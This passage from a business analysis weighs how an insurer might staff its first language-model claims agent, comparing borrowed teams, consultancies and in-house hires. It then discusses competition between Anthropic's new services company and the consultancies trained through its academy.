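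The insurer should probably borrow a team for this first project, even at that price, and have two of its own programmers work on it throughout. Claims files can contain medical and financial details, so the insurer shouldn't learn by trial and error on its first agent. One of the programmers would then be a much stronger candidate for the academy, because she would have built with a language model and helped colleagues use the result. She could lead the second project as a resident. The two projects would cost about $346,000, plus the programmers' time on the first, compared with $600,000 for borrowing a team twice.

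To protect itself, the insurer should specify in the contract that it owns the test cases and that the agent runs in its own cloud account. In the final week of the project, its programmers could operate the agent alone while the visiting engineers watched, and the insurer could withhold part of the fee until its programmers managed this. Before choosing a supplier to lend it engineers, the insurer should compare the suppliers' models on old claims.

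If one of the insurer's programmers had already built a useful tool with a language model, the insurer could nominate her straight away without borrowing a team. If it had no programmers, it might do better to borrow a team from Anthropic's services company, because it would need someone to maintain the agent. Hiring becomes the cheapest choice once there is enough work. Three projects a year would cost $900,000 with borrowed teams, while an engineer with total pay of $250,000 might be able to lead all three.

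### Anthropic's services company and the consultancies it trains

The insurer could also hire a consultancy, perhaps one with engineers from the academy. That consultancy might be bidding against the services company Anthropic helped create. Lichtenberg wrote that the venture puts Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms.

Anthropic says consultancies lead the work at the largest companies, while the new firm will help mid-sized ones that lack engineers. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said demand for Claude was growing faster than "any single delivery model" could handle. The new firm will join the consultancies in the Claude Partner Network.

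This should reassure McKinsey more than it does a boutique, because mid-sized companies are a boutique's natural clients. The academy invites boutiques to train for this work, but one with a single badge holder could end up bidding against a firm that has $1.5 billion behind it and Anthropic engineers on its team. The investors also have connections to hundreds of companies. If Blackstone owns a manufacturer, it has an obvious reason to recommend the services company it helped to found.

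Large consultancies may also face some competition, because some of them want mid-sized customers too. Accenture and Google Cloud started a scheme for mid-sized companies in July, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud and Accenture launch new business group*.

Some partners see a supplier's engineers as a help. Sepehr Noorizadeh is president of BizCloud Experts, a consultancy that works with Amazon. CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead* quotes him as saying of Amazon's unit, "it's not a competitor to us". His reason is that somebody has to extend the system across the customer's business afterwards. He has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Amazon, but his argument makes sense for engineers who leave after 45 days. It is much weaker for Anthropic's services company, which intends to support its customers for years.

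The conflict may cause little trouble while there is more work than engineers to do it. It would become serious if demand slowed, because boutiques and the services company would compete for the same few projects. Consultancies might also worry that what their residents tell Anthropic could reach the services company, since Anthropic's engineers mentor residents on live projects and its applied AI staff work with the services company. Anthropic could address both concerns by keeping the academy's mentors out of the services company's work and publishing how it decides which partner to recommend to a new customer.
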